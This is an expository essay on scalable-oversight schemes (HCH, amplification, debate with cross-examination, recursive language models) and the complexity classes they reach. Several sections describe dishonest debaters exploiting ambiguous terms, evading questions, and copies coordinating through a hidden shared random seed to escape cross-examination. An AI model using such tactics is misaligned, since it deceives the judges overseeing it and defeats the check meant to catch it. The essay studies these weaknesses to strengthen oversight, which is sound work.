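|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1] 1 0 | carry |
| 1 | 0 [1] 0 | carry |
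| 2 | 0 0 [0] | carry |
| 3 | 0 0 [1] | stopped |

The human asked about time 3 hears that at time 2 the machine was in the carry state over a 0. By the rules, it then wrote a 1 and stopped. The human asked about time 2 hears that at time 1 the machine was in the carry state over a 1, with a 0 to its right. It therefore wrote a 0 and moved right, so at time 2 it is over the 0 that was to its right. Another human, asked which symbol was to the right of the head at time 1, hears that the head moved right in the first step. That symbol was therefore two cells to the right of the head at time 0, where the starting tape has a 0.

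None of these humans sees more than a few symbols, however long the tape is. A machine that runs for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, may use a million cells, but a time or a position takes only about 20 binary digits to write. With about 2²⁰ times and 2²¹ positions, there are about 2⁴¹ distinct questions, or two trillion, and the recursion is 2²⁰ levels deep. For a machine that runs for 2 to the power n³ steps, times and positions take about n³ digits to write, which is still polynomial in n, so the method covers all of EXP.

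Another reader of Hubinger's post found proofs of this kind less persuasive than the original proof for debate. In the debate proof, the debaters narrow down a disagreement, which is also how debate is supposed to encourage honesty in practice. By contrast, nobody expects a real team of human consultants to work by tracking the cells of a Turing machine.

### Why short messages stop at EXP

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, but a matching upper bound follows from the number of possible questions. If no message is longer than ℓ binary digits, there are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) questions. An algorithm can list them all in a table, with a blank for each answer, and go through the table repeatedly. At each blank, it simulates the human who receives that question, and it looks up the answers to the human's subquestions in the table. It fills in the blank if all those answers are there and otherwise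 moves on to the next one.

If the recursion always ends, every pass fills at least one blank, so the number of passes is at most the number of questions. The total work is roughly the square of that number, multiplied by the time for simulating one human. When ℓ is polynomial, this is exponential time, so weak HCH can solve only problems in EXP. The path-by-path method used for shallow trees would give a weaker bound, because a single path could be exponentially long.

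Chandra and colleagues use the same procedure to show that alternating machines with polynomial memory decide only problems in EXP. Their table lists every configuration that fits in the memory.

The bound requires a single limit on message length for the whole tree. If each human instead had time polynomial in the length of the question they received, each could pass on a slightly longer question, and after exponentially many levels the questions would be exponentially long. Hubinger's first proof would then work for a tape of any size, and the tree would reach R without pointers. Weak HCH prevents this by limiting every message to a length that the humans can read.

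### When the recursion does not end

Suppose a human who receives a question q asks the model q and then gives the opposite of its answer. The fixed-point equation would require the model's answer to q to be its own opposite, so no model that always gives a definite yes or no can satisfy it. A model that answers at random could satisfy it by saying yes half the time, but its answers would be useless.

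If the human merely repeats the answer, the opposite problem arises, because every model satisfies the equation. Hubinger's definition of access rules out this strategy. In both cases the table-filling algorithm would never fill in the entry for q.

Chandra and colleagues deal with endless computations by adding a third value, "undetermined". Every configuration starts out undetermined, and the procedure changes it to true or false only when the configurations that follow from it determine its value. The result is the least fixed point of this procedure. A universal branch with one false continuation is therefore false even if the other continuation runs forever. A human in HCH who asks subquestions one at a time may miss the false answer, because if the endless question comes first, the human never gets to ask the other one.

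A countdown prevents the problem altogether. Each question includes a number, each human passes on a smaller one, and a human who receives zero gives a default answer. Chandra and colleagues show that an alternating machine can store such a counter in its existing memory without losing any power, because a counter of that length can count more steps than any useful computation takes. The time index serves as the countdown in Hubinger's second proof.

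### A debate with exponentially many rounds

Debate reaches PSPACE with polynomially many rounds, while weak HCH reaches EXP with trees that can be exponentially deep. Because the depths differ, these results don't show that delegation is more powerful than competition. The alternating machines of Chandra and colleagues have the same gap, reaching PSPACE in polynomial time and EXP when only their memory is limited.

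The proof that alternating polynomial memory covers EXP can be played as a debate about the adding machine. Alice claims that at time 3 the machine has stopped over a 0, when it has really stopped over a 1. She must describe time 2 in a way that leads to her claim under the machine's rules. If the machine had still been in the carry state over a 0, it would have written a 1, so she has to say that it had already stopped over a 0. Bob challenges this, and she has to say the same about time 1 and then time 0. The judge can see that the machine is in the carry state at time 0, so Bob wins.

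In the version by Chandra and colleagues, each symbol in the record of the computation depends on four symbols from the step before. Alice says what those four symbols are, the judge checks that they lead to the disputed symbol, and Bob chooses one of them to dispute next. If Alice's claim is false but the four symbols do lead to it, at least one of the four is wrong. The judge has to remember only the current claim, which consists of a time, a position and a symbol.

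For a computation of 2ⁿ steps, such a debate takes up to 2ⁿ rounds, far too many for the judge. In HCH, exponentially many humans share the same work, each doing a short task. If we could compress every debate of this kind into polynomially many rounds, PSPACE would equal EXP.

Delegation and competition do differ when the depth is fixed:

| Levels of the tree or rounds of debate | Question tree | Debate |
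|---|---|---|
| a fixed number | P | a level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| exponentially many | EXP | EXP, if the judge needs only a short memory |

With a fixed number of levels, a tree contains only polynomially many humans, so one polynomial-time algorithm could do all their work. Even a debate with a single message reaches NP, because Alice can search through exponentially many messages before she speaks. A tree has to do this search by branching, so to try every n-bit message it needs about n levels, with each human asking two subquestions.

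### Pointers and strong HCH

Pointers in strong HCH are short labels for pieces of stored text, which can contain further pointers. A human who follows a pointer reads only as much as time allows.

Hubinger uses pointers to repair the chain from his first proof. He stores the tape to the left and right of the head as two linked lists instead of copying the whole tape into each question. Each entry holds one symbol and a pointer to the next cell outwards. When the head moves right, the human adds an entry to the left-hand list with the symbol the head has just written, then takes the first symbol from the right-hand list. The time this takes doesn't depend on the length of the tape. The only other work is copying the original problem into the next question.

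The machine's memory no longer matters, so the chain works for any machine that eventually stops, and the first human does not need to know how long that will take. Strong HCH therefore accesses R.

A question tree whose recursion always ends cannot decide anything outside R, because an ordinary algorithm could play all the humans, store all the text and reach the same answer. The recursion may not end when the question is whether a machine halts. If the machine never stops, the chain of questions about it never ends, and each human would repeat the next one's answer. A model that always outputs "it stops" would then match the humans all along the chain, and so would a model that always outputs "it does not".

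The result assumes that nobody can alter the stored text. Humans in strong HCH pass on text they have never seen, whereas in weak HCH they can read the whole question before acting on it. If somebody changed one symbol far along the tape, nothing would look wrong until the head reached it, perhaps billions of steps later. From then on, every human would correctly apply the rules to a corrupted tape. Append-only storage would prevent this, and the linked lists can work that way, but the humans would still have to trust the storage because they could not check an enormous text themselves. The trained model would also have to answer correctly about texts of every length, because the fixed-point equation has to hold for every question.

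### Hubinger's corrected list

After the second post, the list read as follows:

| Class | Schemes proved to access it |
|---|---|
| P | imitation of the judge |
| PSPACE | debate |
| EXP | amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | debate with cross-examination |
| R | amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

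The three schemes in the same row as weak HCH are there because their human judge can reward exactly the answers HCH would give. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answer instead of writing one to imitate. The human can work out an answer with the model's help and give the model's answer a higher score the closer it is to that one, so the best possible model again satisfies M(q) = H(q, M). Recursive reward modelling trains one model to predict the human's assisted evaluations and another to earn high predicted scores, and it has the same solution under the same scoring rule. Hubinger's first post had already raised the best result for recursive reward modelling from NP to PSPACE. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude, and a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. The human accepts only arguments that derive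 an answer about time i from the first model's answers about time i − 1. If those earlier answers are right and the prediction for time i is wrong, the second model has an argument that will change it. By induction from time 0, only correct predictions are stable. With pointers, the same induction works for whole tapes, and market making reaches R.

The list records what has been proved and doesn't rank the schemes. Weak HCH reaches exactly EXP under a single limit on message length, and debates of polynomial length reach exactly PSPACE. The difference mostly reflects how many steps each scheme may take. If a developer could run only polynomially many levels of questions, the two schemes would be in the same class.

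### Depth and rounds of amplification

Hubinger's definition starts from a model that already satisfies the fixed-point equation, so a deep tree takes no longer than a shallow one. During training, a deeper tree does take longer, because each round of amplification adds only one layer. If X learned to copy the assisted human perfectly in every round, then after d rounds it could answer any question whose tree has d levels.

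For the permutation task with 64 applications, the halving tree has seven levels (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 applications), so X would need seven rounds. If the humans applied the permutation one step at a time, X would need 64 rounds. A quantified formula with n variables takes n + 1 rounds. The machine that runs for 2²⁰ steps takes about a million rounds, and for a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, training would never finish. These counts assume perfect copying. In real training, errors from one round would pass into the next.

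Christiano and colleagues were thinking of tens of layers, and no training run could include exponentially many rounds. PSPACE is therefore a better guide than EXP to what amplification could learn, even under generous assumptions. How the humans split up a question also matters, because the chain and the halving tree give the same answers at the fixed point, but only the halving tree reaches them in a reasonable number of rounds.

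### Recursive calls by language models

Like the humans in HCH, a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study models that can call themselves. Each call opens a fresh context containing only a subtask, and only the answer returns to the calling context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of frames in which the running model reads only the top one. This is close to weak HCH with a language model in place of the human.

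Yang and colleagues find the same classes. With a context of polynomial length, a model that makes no calls can solve only problems in P. Calls to a fixed depth give PSPACE, and calls to unlimited depth give EXP. Yang and colleagues also prove that systems with several models, tools and a program to coordinate them cannot solve a larger class of problems if each context has the same length limit and the models and tools are not too powerful.

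A question tree with a fixed number of levels reaches only P, but Yang and colleagues reach PSPACE at a fixed depth by using tail recursion, in which a call hands over everything that remains to be done. Hubinger's first chain also has this form. Each human only repeats the answer from below, so nobody needs to keep notes while waiting, and a longer chain need not use more memory.

The main proof by Yang and colleagues closely resembles Hubinger's second one. The model calls itself to find the machine's state, the position of its head or the content of a cell at a given time, and each context holds the input and a few short numbers. They calculate that a computation of T steps may take up to about 4ᵀ calls if the model recalculates everything each time. For 2²⁰ steps, that limit has more than 600,000 digits, although there are only about two trillion distinct questions. Storing each answer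 for reuse would reduce the total to exponential time. HCH avoids the repetition by definition, since a model that satisfies the fixed-point equation gives one answer to each question, however often it comes up.

In these theorems the node is a transformer of fixed size, the kind of neural network behind current language models, whereas Hubinger allows any polynomial-time human. This brings the theorems closer to real systems in one respect, but they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them or that a supervisor could trust the answers.

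Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with Go on a 4 × 4 board. (The general problem, on boards of any size, is EXP-complete.) They trained three copies of a model with 3.18 million parameters to reproduce an exact solver's search. One copy wrote the whole search as a single text, one could erase finished parts and keep summaries, and one used recursive calls. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of searches without a mistake, against 73.4% for the single-text model and 71.0% for the summary model. When the models were trained on short searches and tested on longer ones, the recursive model reproduced 38.5%, the single-text model 1.0% and the summary model 5.6%.

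The models received the correct text so far before predicting each new piece, which made the scoring more forgiving. When they had to run the whole search themselves, all three named the right winner at least 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of these answers came from shortcuts, which are easy to find on such a small board. When every step of the search also had to be valid, the recursive model scored 96.9%, the model with summaries 90.6% and the model with a single text 81.6%.

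The recursive model never read more than 54 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the single text grew to as many as 16,356. But recursion did not reduce the total work. In the test on longer searches, the recursive version averaged 9,876 tokens across about 316 contexts, compared with 6,956 tokens for the same search written as one text.

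## How cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination began as a remedy for a practical problem in debates between people. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with human experts standing in for powerful AI systems. One expert defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one. The team's goal was that judges who found the puzzle confusing would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

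At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, so the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably. The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each argument consisted of a few short claims, the next round dealt with one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. This resembled the theoretical game, in which the honest debater can always steer towards a flaw. But the dishonest debater then began to exploit ambiguous words.

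### An iceberg with two meanings

An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. Alice, who is dishonest in this example, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Her argument has two parts:

1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

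"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air, and neither meaning makes both parts of Alice's argument true. The ice alone displaces more water once it sinks lower, but the whole object displaces as much as before, so nothing spills. If Bob attacks the first part, Alice replies that she meant the ice alone, which makes that part true. If he attacks the second, she replies that she meant the whole object, which makes that part true.

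Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bob can explain that Alice has changed her meaning, but the explanation is hard to follow and uses up space when each argument may have only 250 characters. The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because Bob's short statements are ambiguous too. If a term had only two meanings, Bob could ask which one Alice intends before he attacks. The tactic is much harder to beat when a term has more possible meanings than the debate has room to distinguish.

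### Midpoints that nobody can pin down

The midpoint protocol has the same weakness when the machine's state is too large for the transcript, as when Alice said only whether a midpoint was odd or even. Suppose she claims a false final state for a computation of 2ⁿ steps and can give only vague midpoints.

Bob can still find a false half of Alice's computation in the first round. Exactly one midpoint follows from the starting state. If no two states of the machine lead to the same next state, at most one midpoint leads to Alice's false ending. When there is one, it differs from the true midpoint in at least one bit, and Bob can ask Alice for that bit. If her answer matches the true midpoint, he attacks the second half, and otherwise he attacks the first.

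A few rounds later, Alice is describing a midpoint between two vague states, and exponentially many precise states may fit her description. Some could follow from the earlier state and others could lead to the later one, even if none could do both. Bob can ask only polynomially many questions, and these may be too few to show which half contains the error.

### Questions to a frozen copy

Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. To cross-examine Alice, Bob chooses a claim, objection or answer she wrote earlier and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters. A copy of Alice, frozen just after she wrote the chosen text, answers within the same limit and has not seen anything later in the debate.

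Bob may ask several fresh copies, perhaps ten, the same question and choose which answer to show. The judge sees the question, the chosen answer and the name of the debater who gave it. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "displacement" includes displacement by the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack, so it cannot choose the safer meaning. If it says "only the ice", he attacks the second part, because more displacement by the ice does not mean more displacement in total. If it says "ice and air", he attacks the first part. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, he shows the judge the copy's answer.

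Counting primes is a simpler example. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four). She says that three are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". Bob asks a copy of Alice whether the second range includes 5. If it does, Alice has counted 5 twice and her sum is wrong. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7, so her second count is wrong.

A copy may also refuse to answer or complain that the question makes no sense. Bob can then rephrase the question and show the judge that Alice is being evasive. If she won't commit to a claim, she should not be able to use it later. Barnes and colleagues admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules, and that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay the debate and force a draw. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but give no success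 rate.

Copying a debater is easy when the debater is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests running several copies of the model or removing the later messages from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate, asks whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back to the main debate.

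### Colouring a graph too large to write down

A graph problem shows how isolated copies can let debate reach NEXP. The graph has 2ⁿ vertices, and a small circuit computes whether an edge joins two given vertices, as in the NEXP version of the independent-set problem. Alice claims that the vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

Deciding such claims is NEXP-complete, so a debate that can settle them can settle any problem in NEXP once the judge has translated the problem into a graph. The natural proof that the answer is yes is the colouring itself, which for n = 100 would list more than 10³⁰ colours.

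The debate takes four steps:

1. Bob names an edge, for example the one between vertices 5 and 9.
2. The judge runs the circuit on 5 and 9 to confirm that the edge exists.
3. Bob asks one isolated copy of Alice for the colour of vertex 5 and another for the colour of vertex 9. Each copy knows the graph and Alice's claim, but not which edge Bob named.
4. The judge compares the answers. Bob wins if the colours match, or if a copy fails to name one of the three colours.

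In an ordinary debate, Alice would hear which edge Bob had chosen and could always name two different colours. Under cross-examination, the copy of Alice that is asked about vertex 5 does not know whether Bob is testing the edge to 9, to 12 or to some other vertex. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers amount to an exponentially long table with one colour for each vertex. Nobody writes the table down and Bob cannot see all of it, but isolating the copies commits Alice to it, so she can't change it after he names an edge.

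If three colours are enough, Alice can use a correct colouring, and every edge Bob names will have ends of different colours. If three are not enough, every colouring gives both ends of some edge the same colour, and Bob can name that edge.

The smallest graph that needs more than three colours has four vertices, with an edge between every pair. Suppose Alice's copies say that vertex 1 is red, 2 is green, 3 is blue and 4 is red. Bob wins by naming the edge between 1 and 4, which are both red. If the copies knew which edge he had named, the one answering for vertex 4 could say green when the edge led to vertex 1 and red when it led to vertex 2. All six edges would then pass the test, even though the graph has no valid three-colouring.

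Alice might try to avoid being caught by having her copies choose colours at random. If each copy picks uniformly and independently, the two ends of an edge match with probability 1/3. Bob can repeat the question, and the chance that ten trials produce no match is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Repetition doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because a correct colouring never produces a match.

Alice is still likely to be caught if her copies randomise in other ways. With only three colours, the copies name each vertex's most frequent colour at least a third of the time. These favourite colours form a table, so if the graph has no correct colouring, some edge has the same favourite at both ends. When each copy is asked about one end of that edge, both name the shared favourite with probability at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Counting matches on the other colours too raises the minimum to 1/4, which occurs when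 one copy chooses evenly between red and green and the other between red and blue. Ten trials therefore catch Alice more than 94% of the time.

### The argument from a Turing machine

Barnes and colleagues explain the effect with the long computation that caused trouble for the midpoint protocol. Bob questions a copy of Alice frozen at the start of the debate. He may ask for any single bit of the machine's state at any time step.

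Assume that for each such question, the copies give one of the two possible answers more than half the time. These majority answers describe a complete history of the computation. The history may contain exponentially many states, each exponentially long, but a question about it needs to specify only a time and a position. Because Alice claims a false ending, the history must start in the wrong state, end differently from her claim, or break the machine's rules at some step. The first two cases are easy to expose, so the third is the important one.

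Bob now plays as if Alice had published the whole history. She still gives vague midpoints, but he knows where the false step is and always attacks the half that contains it. Eventually the dispute narrows to a single step, which involves only a few bits, and Alice has to state those bits to the judge. If the bits match the history, the judge can see that the step breaks the rules. If she changes one of them, Bob asks the frozen copies for that bit until one contradicts her. Each copy does so with probability above 1/2, so at least one of ten copies will contradict her more than 99.9% of the time.

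Barnes and colleagues spell out only the case in which every bit has a majority answer. If each copy of Alice must answer 0 or 1, the only other case is an exact tie on some bit, and Bob can then show two copies contradicting each other.

A machine that follows fixed rules for exponentially many steps covers EXP. To cover NEXP, the machine must also be able to guess at some of its steps, like the machines in Savitch's theorem. Alice's copies then commit her to the guesses as well. If no sequence of guesses leads to acceptance, any history that starts correctly and ends in acceptance must contain a false step, and Bob can find it as before. Barnes and colleagues link to a separate proof of the full NEXP theorem.

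Once the copies have fixed a history, Bob can name the false step directly, just as he named an edge, so the halving is no longer necessary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses this shortcut for computations that take polynomial time. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where T is the number of steps and l is the length of a query to human judgement. Without cross-examination, it is proportional to S log T, where S is the memory used, and this dependence on memory limits the midpoint protocol. For a computation with about a million steps, a million bits of memory and 100-bit queries, l log T is about 2,000 and S log T is about 20 million.

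### A lower bound without a matching upper bound

These arguments show that debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP. There seems to be no published proof that it cannot decide problems outside NEXP. The theorem MIP = NEXP establishes both bounds, but for provers who cooperate to convince a verifier that the answer is yes.

Debate with cross-examination probably doesn't match NEXP exactly, because a competitive debate must also be right when the answer is no. When the graph has no correct colouring, Bob wins, so the same debate also decides whether colouring the graph is impossible. A yes-answer to that question has no obvious exponentially long proof. Trying every colouring would take doubly exponential time, because there are 3 to the power 2ⁿ colourings. If debate with cross-examination decided exactly the problems in NEXP, every true claim that a graph can't be coloured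 would have an exponentially long proof that an algorithm could check in exponential time. Most complexity theorists doubt this. If they are right, debate with cross-examination also decides some problems outside NEXP.

The upper limit on what debate with cross-examination can decide may depend on details of the rules, such as whether both debaters can cross-examine each other and how their copies may randomise. If all copies answer deterministically, each debater's strategy is an exponentially long table of answers, and an algorithm can try every pair of tables in doubly exponential time. This gives a crude upper bound, far above NEXP.

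### Isolation, prediction and repetition

Changing one assumption at a time in the four-vertex example shows what the proof requires. In each case below, Bob tests one edge once.

| How Alice's copies answer | How Bob chooses the edge | Chance that he catches her |
|---|---|---|
| from a fixed table with one bad edge | he knows the table | 1 |
| from a fixed table with one bad edge | at random | 1/6 |
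| uniformly and independently at random | any edge | 1/3 |
| from one of six tables, chosen by a shared secret signal | any edge | 1/6 |
| after hearing which edge he named | any edge | 0 |

The copies must not learn anything about the debate after they are frozen, and they must not share a secret that Bob lacks. Each of the six tables in the fourth row has its bad edge in a different place, so if the copies can all pick the same table, they stay consistent without becoming predictable. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that teammates can coordinate this way without talking, by agreeing to seed a random number generator from a common clock and use it to select a joint plan. A hidden random seed shared by several copies of a language model could have the same effect.

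Bob also has to predict the copies' answers, because random guessing would almost never find a single bad edge in a graph of 2¹⁰⁰ vertices. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, since both are copies of the same model. Bob would then know what Alice's copies will say or, if they randomise, how often they will give each answer.

Starting from the same model doesn't guarantee this. Alice may use her computation on the details of her own case while Bob uses his on something else. Irving, who led the original work on debate, suggests letting the second debater attend to the first one's thoughts or context, and keeping the two models similar. He expects the method to fail if the first debater is a much stronger or very different model, since it could use arguments that its opponent cannot counter. *How to Avoid Debate* also questions whether it is realistic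 to assume that the debaters are equally able. Even equal debaters can lose track of an argument that is too large for either of them.

The proof also relies on repeated questioning, since a single answer may not reveal that the copies are inconsistent. In the theorem, honest copies never make mistakes. In practice they may, and repetition can then hurt honest debaters too, because the opponent chooses which answer to show. If an honest debater makes a mistake in 1% of answers, an opponent who asks ten times has an almost 10% chance of getting at least one.

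### A game that may have no equilibrium

Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent. Barnes and colleagues suspect that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own), and they worry that this could make training unstable.

They give the example of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper. If the teammates choose uniformly at random, they pick different moves two-thirds of the time. Against opponents who reliably play rock together, they lose 7/9 of the games and win only 1/9. Each team therefore does best by settling on one move, but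 whichever move it settles on, another move beats it.

The graph with four vertices has the same problem. Suppose Bob tests one edge once and the game has an equilibrium. Alice's copies could put their only bad edge on the edge Bob is least likely to test, so her chance of losing would be at most 1/6. But Bob could name the edge where her copies are most likely to match, so by the earlier calculation her chance of losing would be at least 1/4. These bounds contradict each other, so no equilibrium exists.

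If three colours *are* enough, the problem disappears, because Alice settles on a correct colouring and has no reason to change it. When her claim is false, the result depends on who adapts to whom. The NEXP argument lets Bob choose his edge knowing exactly how Alice's copies behave, so he can catch her. If Alice could instead adapt to a fixed choice by Bob, she would change her colouring so that the bad edge was elsewhere. "Optimal play" is therefore a less definite assumption here than in an ordinary debate, where one side always has a winning strategy.

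### Cross-examination with human debaters

People cannot make frozen copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for experiments.

One method is to backtrack. If Alice gives an answer that Bob did not expect, the debaters return to the round that his question was about. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there so that Bob can make different moves. If a debate ends without backtracking, each debater could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has much the same effect as making both commit in advance. The game may take exponentially long, and a losing debater could stall it by backtracking repeatedly, but it can finish quickly if both debaters keep to the spirit of the rules. The method also works only if the debaters talk openly enough to stop surprising each other. Barnes and colleagues accept this reliance on good faith because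 the human game only has to imitate incentives that they intend for machines.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate and leave notes about what they mean, while their partners wait outside. Suppose Bob suspects that Alice has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes only up to the point that the question concerns, then answers the same question. Bob's partner reads everything, including both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If Alice has adjusted her answer, it should look different from her partner's. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

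Commenters on their post soon found ways to exploit it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge even when it suspects nothing. A challenge also shows one partner the whole debate, which a team could use to coordinate its answers. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from using it.

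One commenter proposed a stricter version in which Bob asks a yes-or-no question and wins if Alice and her partner disagree. Guessing would no longer help, but Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently. Alice and her partner could also agree to always say yes. Reversing the wording of the question for one of them at random would stop this, unless they could tell which version they had received.

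Yes-or-no questions can also miss evasion. In a guessing game, Alice might claim to have a word in mind but keep switching to another that fits her earlier answers. If Bob asks whether she has chosen a word, she and her partner can both say yes. He would have to ask them both for the word itself, and then someone must decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer.

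## Which results survive when human judgement is a black box

Classical complexity theory seems to make the second debater unnecessary. In an interactive proof, one prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time judge, who can toss coins in private and base questions on them. If a claim is true, some prover can convince the judge with probability above 2/3, and if it is false, every prover's chance is below 1/3. The judge can repeat the exchange to make mistakes as rare as necessary. The class IP contains the problems whose yes-answers have such proofs. By 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir had shown that IP = PSPACE, so one untrusted prover can do as much as a debate.

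Babai, Fortnow and Lund then showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two provers who cannot communicate can prove the yes-answers to exactly the problems in NEXP. This theorem is known as MIP = NEXP, and cross-examination has also been proven to reach NEXP. In both theorems the judge is unlikely to accept a false claim even if every prover lies, whereas a debate can produce the wrong answer if the honest debater plays badly.

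However, both proofs require a written formula for the test that settles the question, and human judgement doesn't come with one.

### How a judge can catch a single prover

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, illustrate private coins with two graphs. Alice claims that no renumbering of the points turns one graph into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its numbering and asks her which one it was. She can always tell if her claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so she has only a 1/2ⁿ chance of answering n such questions correctly.

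Few problems have such a direct test. To cover PSPACE, the judge turns the problem into arithmetic. Take the formula x ∨ y ("x or y"), and suppose Alice claims that all four ways of setting x and y make it true, when only three do. The judge writes 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes

f(x, y) = x + y − xy.

On zeros and ones, f agrees with the formula, so its four values add up to the number of successful settings, which is three. But f also has a value at points such as x = 5, y = 7, which don't correspond to any setting of the variables. Babai and colleagues describe a protocol that uses these extra points:

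1. The judge asks for the sum f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a function of x. The true function is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so Alice can't give it. She says that the sum is 2 for every x, which makes a total of 4.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 5, and sets x to it. Alice must now defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2, when the true sum is 6.
3. The judge asks for f(5, y) as a function of y. The true function is 5 − 4y. Alice says 5 − 8y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2.
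4. The judge picks another random number, say 7. Alice's function gives −51 there. The judge calculates f(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 and rejects her claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number gives Alice at most a 1/100 chance of escaping detection, and her total chance is at most 2%. A formula with n variables takes n rounds and may need curves instead of lines, but two different curves of low degree still cross only a few times. Shamir's proof extends the method to formulas with alternating quantifiers.

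The judge needs the extra points to catch lies reliably. Alice's first function was wrong at x = 0 but right at x = 1, so a judge choosing randomly between 0 and 1 would have missed the lie half the time. With n variables, the judge could miss it with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A random opponent has the same problem in the prime-counting debate. But a polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong at nearly all the extra points, so a judge who picks one of those at random is likely to catch the lie.

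### Counting the texts a person would approve

Suppose the question is how many of the 2ⁿ texts of n bits a particular person would approve. A debate can settle this by repeatedly halving the range of texts, as it does for primes. After n rounds one text is left, and the judge asks the person about it. For texts of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, this takes 1,000 rounds and one question to the person.

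The single-prover protocol fails even for texts of two bits. Suppose the person approves 01, 10 and 11 but not 00. These verdicts match the formula x ∨ y, so the conversation with Alice can go exactly as before. At the end, the judge needs the value at x = 5, y = 7, but there is no such text to show the person. The value does exist mathematically, as a combination of the four verdicts:

f(5, 7) = 24 f(0, 0) − 28 f(0, 1) − 30 f(1, 0) + 35 f(1, 1)

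Substituting the person's verdicts gives −23 again. But to calculate this, the judge would have to ask about every text, and for texts of n bits the sum has 2ⁿ terms. Alice could state the number, but the judge couldn't check it. With a known formula, the judge only had to substitute 5 and 7 for x and y.

Developers could train a model to predict the person's verdicts, and the model's weights would define a formula. A proof based on that formula would show what the model predicts, but the judge would still need to know whether the person agrees with that prediction.

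A result *relativises* if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The debate about approved texts relativises because the judge only asks the person a question and uses the reply, but the single-prover argument doesn't because the judge also needs the formula behind the replies. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule where people do the judging, but the algebraic methods still work where a known program can check the answer, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs.

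### Oracles that no single prover can handle

To rule out all protocols, researchers construct an oracle and prove that every protocol fails with it. Showing that one protocol fails isn't enough, because a better one might succeed.

In 1986, before anyone had proved that IP = PSPACE, Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short proofs, such as whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, recalls that he and Sipser then conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Three years later, Fortnow and three colleagues proved that every coNP problem has an interactive proof. Their proof could not relativise, because its conclusion is false with the earlier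 oracle.

Fortnow and Sipser designed their oracle to defeat interactive proofs. Chang and colleagues obtained the same kind of failure with a random oracle, which approves each text independently with probability 1/2. Their problem was to decide whether the number of approved n-bit texts is odd. Like other counting problems, it is in PSPACE whatever the oracle.

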